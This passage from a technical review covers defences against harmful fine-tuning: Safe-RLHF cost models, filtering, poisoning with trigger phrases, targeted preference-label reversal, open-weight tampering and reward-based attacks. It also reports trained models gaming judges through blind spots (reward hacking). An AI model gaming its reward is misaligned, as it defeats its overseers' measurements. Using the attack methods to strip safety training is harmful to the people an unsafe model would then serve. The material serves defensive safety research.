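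Pandit and colleagues report a very high false-alarm rate for Safe-RLHF's published cost model. They collected 1,000 answers from a Safe-RLHF model, and human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. The cost model passed only 94 of the 1,000, including 86 that the experts judged safe, so its false-alarm rate was at least 88%. For example, it flagged a reply to a novelist in which the model said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It also flagged a refusal in which social engineering was described as "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to words more than to meaning.

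This rate is hard to reconcile with other measurements. In Dai and colleagues' test, their first cost model gave fewer than 5% of answers a cost with the wrong sign. Peng and colleagues found that the same published cost model scored 90.58% of a Safe-RLHF model's answers as safe on its usual test prompts. Pandit and colleagues' test set contains many jailbreaks and harmless uses of alarming words, so unfamiliar data probably explains part of the gap. Differences in how the groups calculated the scores may also contribute.

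Pandit and colleagues also blame the rankings for the false alarms. They argue that $k$ answers to a prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above zero. This does not follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes two label terms for every comparison. If two harmless answers are compared and the safer one has a cost of −4, the loss terms for the other balance at a cost of −2, which is still below zero. The false alarms must therefore have another cause, such as the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words.

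*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training failure involving a reward model that favoured the language of refusal. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologising because apologies received inflated rewards, and the training collapsed.

### How a rare missed answer becomes common

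The reassuring result for random misses fails when the cost model always misses a particular harmful answer. Suppose the model gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, the cost model scores it the same as the harmless answers, and the reward model rates it 6 points higher. In the closed form from Chittepu and colleagues, the costs cancel and the optimum multiplies the answer's odds by $\exp(6/\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, that factor is about 403, so the new probability is

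$$\frac{0.001\,e^{6}}{0.001\,e^{6}+0.999}\approx 29\%.$$

The result depends heavily on the reward advantage:

| Reward advantage of the missed answer | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 8 | 75% |

One round of self-sampled rejection would raise the same answer's probability to at most 0.17% if the classifier accepted 60% of the model's answers. The method treats all accepted answers alike, so it doesn't favour a harmful answer that the classifier missed.

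A stricter limit on cost does not solve the problem. The missed answer and the harmless ones have the same cost, so a higher $\lambda$ leaves their relative odds unchanged. The higher $\lambda$ removes the harmful answers that the cost model catches, and part of their probability shifts to the missed answer. The rectified cost does not help either, since the missed answer has no positive cost.

At Dai and colleagues' setting of $\beta=0.1$, with $\lambda$ at 1, their implementation multiplies the reward gap by 10 in the exponent. An advantage of 0.6 would then be enough to reach 29%. Training usually stops before the optimum and can reinforce only answers that the model produces. A few thousand samples would probably include an answer with a probability of 0.1%, but not one with a probability of one in a billion.

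#### A test with Safe-RLHF's own reward model

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured this kind of amplification without training a model. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts, removed the answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and picked the remaining answer with the highest score from Safe-RLHF's published reward model. They then used a second classifier, from HarmBench, to check whether the chosen answer was harmful.

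With one answer to choose from, the second classifier classified 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter as harmful. With 256, the rate rose to 13.4%. The experimenters found no comparable rise when they picked at random among the accepted answers, which is what self-sampled rejection aims to imitate. The increase is better evidence of amplification than the 9.1% itself, because the second classifier also makes mistakes and some of the 9.1% may only be disagreement between the two classifiers.

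Wachi and colleagues found that a harmful answer was selected in 1.6% of cases because no safe answer had passed the filter, and in another 11.7% because the reward model scored it above an available safe answer. As the number of candidates grew, the first share fell and the second rose, so the overall increase in harmful answers came from the reward model's scoring.

They then kept the same answers and filter but used a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The rate of harmful choices fell to 6.8%, below the starting rate. Optimising the reward therefore makes missed harm more common only if the reward model tends to score it higher. Safe-RLHF may be especially vulnerable to this because its reward model learns from rankings of helpfulness alone, so it isn't trained to give lower scores to harmful answers that the cost model misses.

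Wachi and colleagues also prove that a filter's high average accuracy does not prevent this failure. If the highest-scoring accepted answers are mostly harmful, a harmful choice becomes almost certain as the number of candidates grows, however rarely the filter misses harmful answers. In one simulation, 1% of the candidates were harmful answers that passed the filter, and some of these had greatly inflated rewards. The rate of harmful choices rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

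Limiting how far the final choice can move from random selection among the accepted answers bounds the amplification, but it does not remove the harmful answers that passed. It can also make a good reward model less effective. With Skywork, a method that uses such a limit chose harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring answer.

#### Reinforcement learning against a judge with a blind spot

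This problem is generally called reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the judge's score while the quality it should measure stops improving or declines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a standard way to measure it. Researchers train against one reward model and score the results with another not used in training. A growing gap between the two scores shows that the trained model is exploiting peculiarities of the first reward model.

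Recent experiments show that a small verifier error can quickly come to dominate what a model learns. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic tasks in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of problems solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the share stopped rising at 64.3%. The damage grew with how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger brought, the same two quantities that determine the probability of the missed answer in the calculation above. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

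Unintended blind spots have the same effect. After training against one language-model judge, 94% of the outputs were little more than the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Exploitation is not inevitable, though. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, the models learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps.

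These experiments concern correct answers and planted or accidental quirks, and none of them corrupts a Safe-RLHF cost model. They support the prediction about how misses spread, but not any particular rate of harmful answers. Also, unlike an empty answer, a harmful one may deserve a high helpfulness score, so the developer may not be able to tell from the reward that anything is wrong.

Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on the model's latest answers in each round, which can expose some kinds of answer it misjudges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

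Targeted repairs have similar limits. In the experiments with empty answers, researchers searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. The repaired judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of mathematics problems. But a new search found strings that repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

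## How the share of harmful data changes each defence

A small share of harmful data can do almost as much damage as a large one. *Shape it Up!* replaced 5% of a set of GSM8K mathematics problems with PureBad examples and fine-tuned the small Llama model on the result. With no defence, the model scored 4.23 on AdvBench, hardly better than the 3.27 it scored after training on PureBad alone.

PureBad has 100 examples. If the mixture included each of them once, both runs trained on the same 100 harmful examples for ten passes, and only the number of harmless examples differed. The comparison would then suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share.

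### How fast harm rises without a defence

Other experiments show a more gradual rise. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, some of them film reviews from SST2 and the rest harmful answers from BeaverTails. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* reports a similar test on Llama-3-8B, with safety training on either 1,000 or 10,000 examples followed by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from GSM8K and BeaverTails. The table gives harmful scores, where lower is better.

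| Harmful share | Llama-2-7B, film reviews | Llama-3-8B, mathematics, 1,000 safety examples first | Llama-3-8B, mathematics, 10,000 safety examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 21.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 33.7 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | not tested | not tested |
| 30% | not tested | 78.2 | 57.3 |
| 50% | not tested | 79.8 | 71.3 |

Most of the damage occurs with small shares of harmful data. For the Llama-3 model with less safety training, raising the share from 0% to 10% added 43 points to the harmful score, and raising it from 30% to 50% added less than two. Ten times as much safety training beforehand cut the score by two thirds at a 10% share, but by only about a tenth at 50%.

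Booster, a defence that prepares the starting model by simulating attacks on it, fails in a similar way. In Hu and colleagues' tests, its harmful score was 8.3 with 10% harmful data, 25.5 with 20%, 68.4 with 40%, and about 76 or 77 from 50% upwards. A defence that scores well at the 10% share used in many papers may therefore give almost no protection against a malicious upload.

Accuracy on the customer's task can rise when the upload is contaminated. With plain SFT, accuracy on the film reviews was 81.54% when the upload was clean and 91.74% when 5% of it was harmful, so a customer who checked only accuracy would prefer the contaminated model. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model less adaptable and that the harmful examples reversed this effect.

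### Share or number

The experiments in the table kept the upload at 1,000 examples, so the share and the number of harmful examples rose together. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* has the same limitation, because its 2025 experiments add 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful pairs to each of five fixed datasets.

Hu and colleagues also tested Booster on uploads of different sizes, keeping the harmful share at 10%. These runs and their earlier ones include three pairs with the same number of harmful examples but different harmful shares.

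| Harmful examples | Smaller upload | Harmful score | Larger upload | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% of 500 | 3.8 | 5% of 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 15% of 1,000 | 14.2 | 10% of 1,500 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 20% of 1,000 | 25.5 | 10% of 2,000 | 33.6 |

Diluting the harmful examples did not protect the model. The larger upload did slightly more damage every time, perhaps because 20 passes over more data meant more training steps.

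Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution over a much wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones and trained for one pass over the data. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and a hundredfold increase in harmless data made little difference. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

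The trigger-based attack may be unusually hard to dilute with harmless data, because the trigger never appears in that data and so nothing there teaches the model to ignore it. Harmless examples might interfere more with an ordinary harmful upload, which has no trigger.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four models on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%, and scored how closely each change in the weights resembled the change caused by training on only harmful examples. The harmful share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this score, while the number of harmful examples alone explained 61% to 76%. When two sets had the same number of harmful examples, training on the one with the higher share always produced the higher score.

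The disagreement largely disappears once repetition is counted. Bao and colleagues always trained for 100 steps with 16 examples per step, which makes 1,600 presentations however small the set. Twenty harmful examples in a set of 50 would appear 640 times in total, but in a set of 200 they would appear only 160 times. If $S$ is the number of steps, $B$ the batch size and $p$ the harmful share, the expected number of harmful presentations is

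$$S\,B\,p.$$

With $S$ and $B$ fixed, the number of times training presents a harmful example depends only on the share $p$. If training instead makes $E$ passes over $n$ examples, then $SB=En$ and that number is $E\,np$, which for fixed $E$ depends only on the number of harmful examples, $np$. All three studies therefore fit the view that damage depends mainly on how often training presents a harmful example.

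That view is only approximate. Hu and colleagues' results differ between runs that presented harmful examples the same number of times, and Bao and colleagues measured weights rather than safety, although their measure correlates with the success rate of attacks on the four models (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93). The view implies that if a provider trains for a fixed number of passes, a customer can't make 100 harmful examples safe by adding thousands of good ones.

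### What a filter leaves behind

Data filtering changes both the share and the number. With a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, it keeps a fraction $m$ of the harmful examples and $1-f$ of the harmless ones. The harmful share after filtering is therefore

$$p'=\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The next table applies this formula to an upload of 1,000 examples, using a false-alarm rate of 1% and the miss rates of the two classifiers in *Shape it Up!*.

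| Harmful share before | Miss rate | Harmful examples left | All examples left | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.5 | 942 | 0.16% |
| 5% | 18% | 9 | 950 | 0.95% |
| 50% | 3% | 15 | 510 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 90 | 585 | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3% | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 180 | 180 | 100% |

If the whole upload is harmful, everything that gets through the filter is harmful. The filter then reduces only the number of harmful examples, not their share, but this still helps if training runs for a fixed number of epochs.

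The classifier must also miss a much smaller fraction of the harmful examples when they make up more of the upload. To bring the harmful share below 1% with the same false-alarm rate, it can miss up to 19% of the harmful examples in an upload with a 5% share, 1% at a 50% share, and about 0.1% at a 90% share.

A filter that keeps a fixed share of the data has even more trouble. SEAL, which learns from trusted safe data which examples to keep, retained 80% of the upload in *Shape it Up!*. When 10% of the upload was harmful, SEAL could in principle have removed every harmful example, but the model scored only 15.77 on AdvBench. When the whole upload was harmful, SEAL still had to keep 80% of it, and the model scored 8.27.

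*GradShield* (2026) describes a filter that searches for a suitable threshold for each dataset. The experiments used 1,000 examples, with harmful shares from 10% to 90%. One round of searching was enough at 10% and 30%, and a second round helped at 50% and 70%. At 90%, two rounds cut the attack success rate from 97% to 25%.

A provider can also use the amount of data that the classifier flags. The expected share is

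$$r=p(1-m)+(1-p)f.$$

A low harmful share makes an attack harder to notice without necessarily making it weaker. With a miss rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag 1% of a clean upload, 5.8% of one with a 5% harmful share and 97% of a wholly harmful one. The provider can decline the wholly harmful job, but a malicious user could hide 100 harmful examples among 9,900 harmless ones. The classifier would then flag about 2% of the upload, which is hard to tell from an honest customer's false alarms, and it would miss the same three harmful examples as if the 100 had been uploaded alone.

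### Why filtering did worse at 5% than at 100%

*Shape it Up!* reports that filtering worked better when more of the upload was harmful, the opposite of what the formula suggests. With the same classifier and small Llama model, filtering gave an AdvBench score of 55.19 when 5% of the data was harmful and 79.23 when all of it was. The HEx-PHI scores were 41.82 and 56.36.

A likely reason is that the wholly harmful upload left almost nothing to train on. The three leaked examples allowed only about 10 training steps, so the model had little chance to move from its starting score of 90.19. If the mixed upload contained each PureBad example once, it had 2,000 examples, and ten passes over the examples that remained would take about 4,760 steps.

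The same three leaked examples would appear ten times each in both runs, so the extra steps were nearly all on mathematics. Those steps could still have made the leaks more damaging. In the shorter run, the three examples fit in one batch and produce one update per pass. In the longer run, they usually fall in different batches and produce three updates per pass. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a model's pretraining data, they found that the model learned the attack less efficiently if the poisoned examples were packed densely into the same batches. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the attack.

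Another possible cause is drift from training on the harmless data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that three models had harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, after one pass over Dolly, a general instruction dataset. Their scores were substantially lower before that training.

However, the settings there were much harsher. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 100 times that in *Shape it Up!*. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that even harmless examples chosen for their damaging effect did the most harm at learning rates above 0.00005, ten times the rate in *Shape it Up!*. Harm also peaked at about 50 to 100 of these examples, then fell as the experimenters added more.

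GSM8K looks fairly harmless. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, models fine-tuned on clean GSM8K data had harmful scores between 2.2 and 4.9. In *Shape it Up!*, a model trained with token weighting learned from the mathematics problems at almost full weight and still scored 95.00 on AdvBench with the 5% upload. That result does not quite rule out drift, because token weighting also penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions on the harmful examples, which may have protected its refusals while it learned mathematics. Filtering discards those examples, so it loses any such protection.

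The main cause is therefore probably the amount of training rather than drift, though the two could combine and both scores come from single runs. *Shape it Up!* does not include two runs that would help to settle this, one on clean GSM8K data alone and one on the three leaked examples for as many updates as they received in the mixture. Without them, 55.19 is the more realistic guide to what a careless customer would get from filtering alone, because the score of 79.23 comes from a model that had hardly been fine-tuned.

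### Adding trusted safe data

Filtering works much better when the provider adds trusted safe data, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. *Shape it Up!* tested this with an entirely harmful upload and with the 9:1:1 mixture of GSM8K, PureBad and safe data described earlier, where 10% of the customer's own upload is harmful. The table compares the AdvBench scores.

| Harmful share of upload | Safe data added | Plain SFT | Filtering | Token weighting |
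|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 4.23 | 55.19 | 95.00 |
| 10% | Yes | 89.50 | 94.23 | 97.50 |
| 100% | No | 3.27 | 79.23 | 89.42 |
| 100% | Yes | 68.65 | 99.23 | 99.62 |

When the provider added safe data, filtering raised the score over plain SFT by only five points for the lightly contaminated upload, but by 31 points for a wholly harmful one. Filtering increases the ratio of safe to harmful examples by removing 97% of the harmful ones.

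This also explains how the filtered model could end up safer than the released one, since the provider was in effect giving it more safety training. That training may also make the model refuse harmless requests. *Shape it Up!* mentions this risk as one reason a provider might not have safe data, but its tests do not measure how often the models refuse such requests. Adding safe data did not lower accuracy on GSM8K, which was 35.56% for filtering with safe data and 34.65% without.

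Safety examples seem to be more effective during fine-tuning than before it. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* compared the two approaches on an upload with a 10% harmful share. Training on 10,000 safety examples and then on the upload gave a harmful score of 16.2. Training the original model, which had no safety training, on the upload and 1,000 safety examples together gave 2.0. At a 50% share, the scores were 71.3 and 15.7, and the joint method also solved more of the mathematics problems, 45.0% compared with 37.1%.

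The starting model differs between those two methods, so timing may not be the only cause. A method called SafeInstruct mixes safe examples into the fine-tuning data of a model that already has safety training. The resulting model's harmful score was 6.4 when 10% of the data was harmful, but 53.7 when 50% was. Safe data during training helps, but if the amount is fixed, the share of harmful data still matters.

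Hu and colleagues' own defence comes closest to doing so. It trains on the safe data and the upload together, and weights each uploaded example. It lowers an example's weight if its loss is above the weighted average, because that suggests the example conflicts with what the model is learning from the safe data. The harmful score stayed between 1.1 and 1.8 at every share of harmful data from 0% to 100%, and was 1.7 with only 100 safe examples at a 10% share. Because the weights are relative, the method can't lower the total weight of an entirely harmful upload. The safe data probably provides much of the protection in that case.

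#### A misleading table of harm levels

*Shape it Up!* also tested token weighting with six different shares of harmful data. The AdvBench score stayed between 98.46 and 99.62 from 0% to 80% harmful data, then dropped to 89.42 at 100%. The HEx-PHI score fell from 93.03 at 80% to 72.12 at 100%. These drops are more likely due to a change in the set-up than to a threshold somewhere above 80%.

All four scores in the 100% row, including those for general knowledge and science, are identical to those from the PureBad test without safe data, while the 80% row matches the PureBad test with safe data on all four. Going from 80% to 100% in the table therefore appears to remove the safe data as well as raise the harmful share. With safe data, the method scored 99.62 on AdvBench even when the whole upload was harmful, so there is no sign of a threshold in the harmful share.

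The rows may match because the harm level is the harmful share of a mixture of PureBad and safe data, so a dataset at 100% contains no safe data. If so, each row also has less safe data than the one before, and the table can't show the effect of the harmful share by itself.

### When harmful prompts are rare in Safe-RLHF

When harmful data is a small share of the dataset, rejection sampling has fewer harmful samples to remove, but Safe-RLHF's limit on the average cost may have no effect because the average may already be below it.

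Suppose 1% of the training prompts are harmful requests. The model answers all of them harmfully, at a cost of +5, and every other answer has a cost of −1. The average cost is

$$0.01\times5+0.99\times(-1)=-0.94.$$

This is well below a limit of 0, so safety compensation lets $\lambda$ fall even though the model complies with every harmful request.

If refusals also have a cost of −1, the limit allows at most one sixth of all answers to be harmful. The protection this gives depends on how many prompts invite harmful answers.

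| Harmful share of prompts | Average cost if the model complies with all of them | Harmful prompts it may comply with at a limit of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.94 | 100% |
| 5% | −0.70 | 100% |
| 20% | +0.20 | 83% |
| 50% | +2.00 | 33% |
| 100% | +5.00 | 17% |

If a provider took its training prompts from the customer's upload, a 5% harmful share would leave Safe-RLHF's limit inactive, while a wholly malicious upload would trigger it at once. The provider would therefore have the least protection against a careless customer's data.

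The provider can avoid this by choosing the harmful prompts itself and calculating their average cost separately. In the example, that average is +5 however many mathematics problems the customer adds. A limit on the rectified cost, which counts negative costs as zero, would also reveal the problem, because the average would be +0.05 instead of −0.94. But rare prompts would still give a weak and irregular signal. At a 1% share, 28% of batches of 128 prompts would contain no harmful request.

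### Harmful preference labels

Safe-RLHF also depends on the people who label its data. An annotator, or someone with access to the dataset, could reverse rankings so that the reward or cost model learns to favour harmful answers. The number of reversed labels needed depends on whether they are random or aimed at one kind of content.

Let $P$ be the probability that an honest annotator prefers the better of two answers. If a random fraction $q$ of the labels is reversed, the better answer wins with probability

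$$P'=(1-q)P+q(1-P)=q+(1-2q)P.$$

When a share $q$ of the labels is reversed at random, the better answer is still preferred more often than not as long as $q$ is below one half, but the gap between the two scores shrinks. A gap that would be 2 without reversals falls to 1.4 with 10% of labels reversed and to 0.6 with 30%. In Safe-RLHF, a higher $\lambda$ can partly make up for a smaller gap in cost, but there is no comparable correction for a smaller gap in reward.

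An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse needs far fewer, because they can target a single topic and reverse only rankings that favour the better answer. The preference on that topic flips once they reverse more than $P-\tfrac12$ of its labels. For a gap of 2, $P$ is 88%, so they need 38% of the labels. If the topic makes up 2% of the dataset, that is less than 0.8% of all labels, and the reward model's overall accuracy would hardly change.

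The cost model has some protection because it learns from safety labels as well as rankings. Suppose an attacker reverses every ranking between a harmful answer and a safe one but leaves the safety labels alone. The ranking term pushes the harmful answer's cost below the safe one's, while the classification terms push the other way. With the loss that Dai and colleagues published, these terms balance when both costs are exactly zero. If even a few of the rankings are correct, the harmful answer keeps a positive cost. The attacker can therefore stop the cost model from distinguishing harmful answers from safe ones on a topic by reversing every ranking, but must also corrupt the safety labels to make harmful answers look safe.

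#### What robust training recovers

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its theory covers simple models that score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can therefore calculate the possible shift from each pair before training, without knowing which labels an attacker reversed.

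The defence assumes that the attacker reversed at most $K$ of the $N$ labels. It removes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential impact, whether or not anyone tampered with them. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest impact, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the one for clean data by at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

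The defence's bound grows with the share of reversed labels. It does not show that the defence helps, because ordinary DPO on the corrupted data has a simpler bound, $\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}$, which is never larger. If every pair has the same impact and 5% of the labels are reversed, the defence's bound is about three times as large as the bound for ordinary DPO. Part of the extra error comes from discarding comparisons whose labels were not reversed.

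The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, so experiments are a better guide. On three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that removing pairs helped most when the attacker had mainly reversed high-impact pairs. An attacker who reverses other pairs avoids the filter. The developer must also guess $K$ in advance, and if nobody has tampered with the data, the method still discards $K$ good comparisons.

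## When the user controls the reward or holds the weights

Data filtering requires the user to upload training data that the provider can screen, and Safe-RLHF during fine-tuning requires the provider to set the training objective. On a service that offers reinforcement learning, the user may send only prompts and a function that scores the model's answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights controls the whole training process. Rejection sampling and Safe-RLHF can then help only as part of the developer's safety training before release, so it matters whether refusals learned by reinforcement learning withstand harmful fine-tuning longer than those learned by SFT.

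### Durability by training method

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (2025), Gong, Ran and colleagues took three open models that had different safety training and fine-tuned them on the same harmful examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and then asked each model 50 harmful questions. One of the models was Beaver-7B-v1.0, the first of three that Dai and colleagues trained with Safe-RLHF. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier labelled harmful, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models.

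| Model | Safety training | Before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 2% | 91% | 88% |
| Beaver-7B-v1.0 | RLHF | 40% | 79% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | SFT | 64% | 89% | 92% |

The models started 62 points apart and finished within six points of one another, a gap of three questions out of 50. A different set of ten examples did much less damage, leaving them at 8%, 48% and 89%. Llama's heavier safety training therefore gave it some resistance to a weak attack but none to a stronger one.

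The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training method. The three models' developers used different data in different amounts, and Llama had both kinds of training. The 100 harmful answers also came from an Alpaca model, and Dai and colleagues built Beaver from Alpaca, so fine-tuning may have moved Beaver back towards its earlier behaviour. A fair test would train one copy of a base model by SFT and another by reinforcement learning until both refused equally often, then fine-tune both on the same harmful data. Gong and colleagues' result supports the narrower conclusion that a published Safe-RLHF model lost most of its remaining refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

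Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same fragility in six newer models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, most with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench prompts before LoRA training on 100 harmful examples and 0% to 6% afterwards, when Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe. Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which had learned from preference pairs, did no better than the other models.

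The same study suggests why the training method might matter so little. The experimenters trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's internal representations, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. It still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. When they copied the original model's internal state at a middle layer into the damaged model, refusals came back. The damaged models could therefore still tell the prompts apart but no longer acted on the difference. Three base models without any safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so this ability seems to come from pretraining. If so, safety training by any method mainly adds the link between recognising a harmful prompt and refusing it, which a small amount of fine-tuning can break.

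Lee and colleagues tried to protect the link by freezing every layer up to the depth where copying restored refusals. After training on 100 harmful examples, the six models still refused at most 3% of the prompts, because training changed the layers above instead. Freezing did make the answers less harmful by Llama Guard's rating, and many of them now carried a legal or ethical warning. Freezing worked much better on lightly contaminated data. Llama-3.1-8B refused 74% to 92% of the time when five of 100 examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% of the time when 15 were. A provider could use freezing to protect a careless customer, but someone who holds the weights can unfreeze the layers.

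### Open weights under a determined attacker

An attacker with the weights can also try many training settings and keep the best result. Hossain and colleagues built this kind of search into *TAMPERBENCH*. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without the model losing more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request.

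Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, size gave no protection. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under the same attack.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions, which have had all of the developer's later training, including safety training, gave opposite results in two model families. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its base model. Post-trained Llama 3 models usually scored slightly higher than their base models. After tampering, they refused about as often as the base models but wrote better answers to harmful requests. Post-training improves both refusals and the ability to follow instructions, and only that ability seems to have survived the tampering.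 Because post-training mixes several methods, these results cannot separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning either.

Defences that a developer applies before release did little to reduce the harm from malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models. Four, including Booster, left the average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Among the defended models that other groups had published, one trained with TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12. Its MMLU-Pro score before attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

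The defences looked better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. Booster held Qwen3-8B's harm to 0.07 when its settings were tuned for this attack, compared with 0.56 at its default settings. Against the full-strength attack, harm reached at least 0.82 with every defence, tuned or not. A developer who releases the weights can therefore hope to make accidental damage less likely, but has no demonstrated way to stop a deliberate attacker.

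### Training on a reward that the user supplies

A user who supplies a reward does not need to write any harmful answers, because the model produces its own and a reward that favours harmful ones makes them more common. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, found that this can remove refusals while leaving the model's abilities almost intact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful test requests rose from 6% to 79%, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 89.4% to 89.2%. SFT on harmful answers, at three learning rates and with similar computing resources, produced unsafe rates of 30% to 68%. The two higher unsafe rates came with GSM8K accuracy below 50%.

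Training on the model's own answers probably explains much of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT, but the difference also depends on how carefully an attacker tunes SFT. Hossain and colleagues searched many more settings, and their SFT attacks averaged harm scores above 0.8 while staying within the limit on lost ability. In Feng and colleagues' results, the gap was also smaller on Ministral-8B, where the gentlest SFT gave 69% unsafe answers with no loss on GSM8K, compared with 84% unsafe answers for reinforcement learning.

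A provider can still screen the user's prompts, but Karne showed that classifiers miss many politely worded requests. Recent defences instead exploit the fact that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If the model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, a group of four answers contains at least one harmful answer in 19% of cases. If it complies 0.1% of the time, this falls to 0.4%, so there is rarely a harmful answer for the user's reward to reinforce.

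#### Making refusals nearly certain

TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' defence, trains the model before release to answer harmful prompts in nearly the same way every time. It measures variety by entropy, which for the next token is

$$H=-\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the reinforcement-learning gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the model's expected entropy. The square root makes this a slow defence, because entropy has to fall a hundredfold to reduce the bound tenfold.

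Minimising entropy directly on a list of harmful prompts helped only partly. After a later attack, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave unsafe answers to 42% of the test requests, because its answers to some unfamiliar prompts remained varied. Feng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model generates several answers to each harmful prompt and receives a higher reward when their entropy is lower. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

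The reward measures how certain the model is, not whether its answer is safe. It strengthens refusals because the starting model already refuses most harmful prompts. If the model usually answers a prompt harmfully, the same reward could make it more certain of the harmful answer, so the method depends on good safety training beforehand.

A second part of the defence makes the model fall apart if an attacker does manage to move it away from refusing. Let $y^*$ be the next token of the refusal. At intervals during training, the method adds the loss

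$$-(1-\eta)\log p(y^*)-\eta\sum_{v\neq y^*} z_v\log p(v),$$

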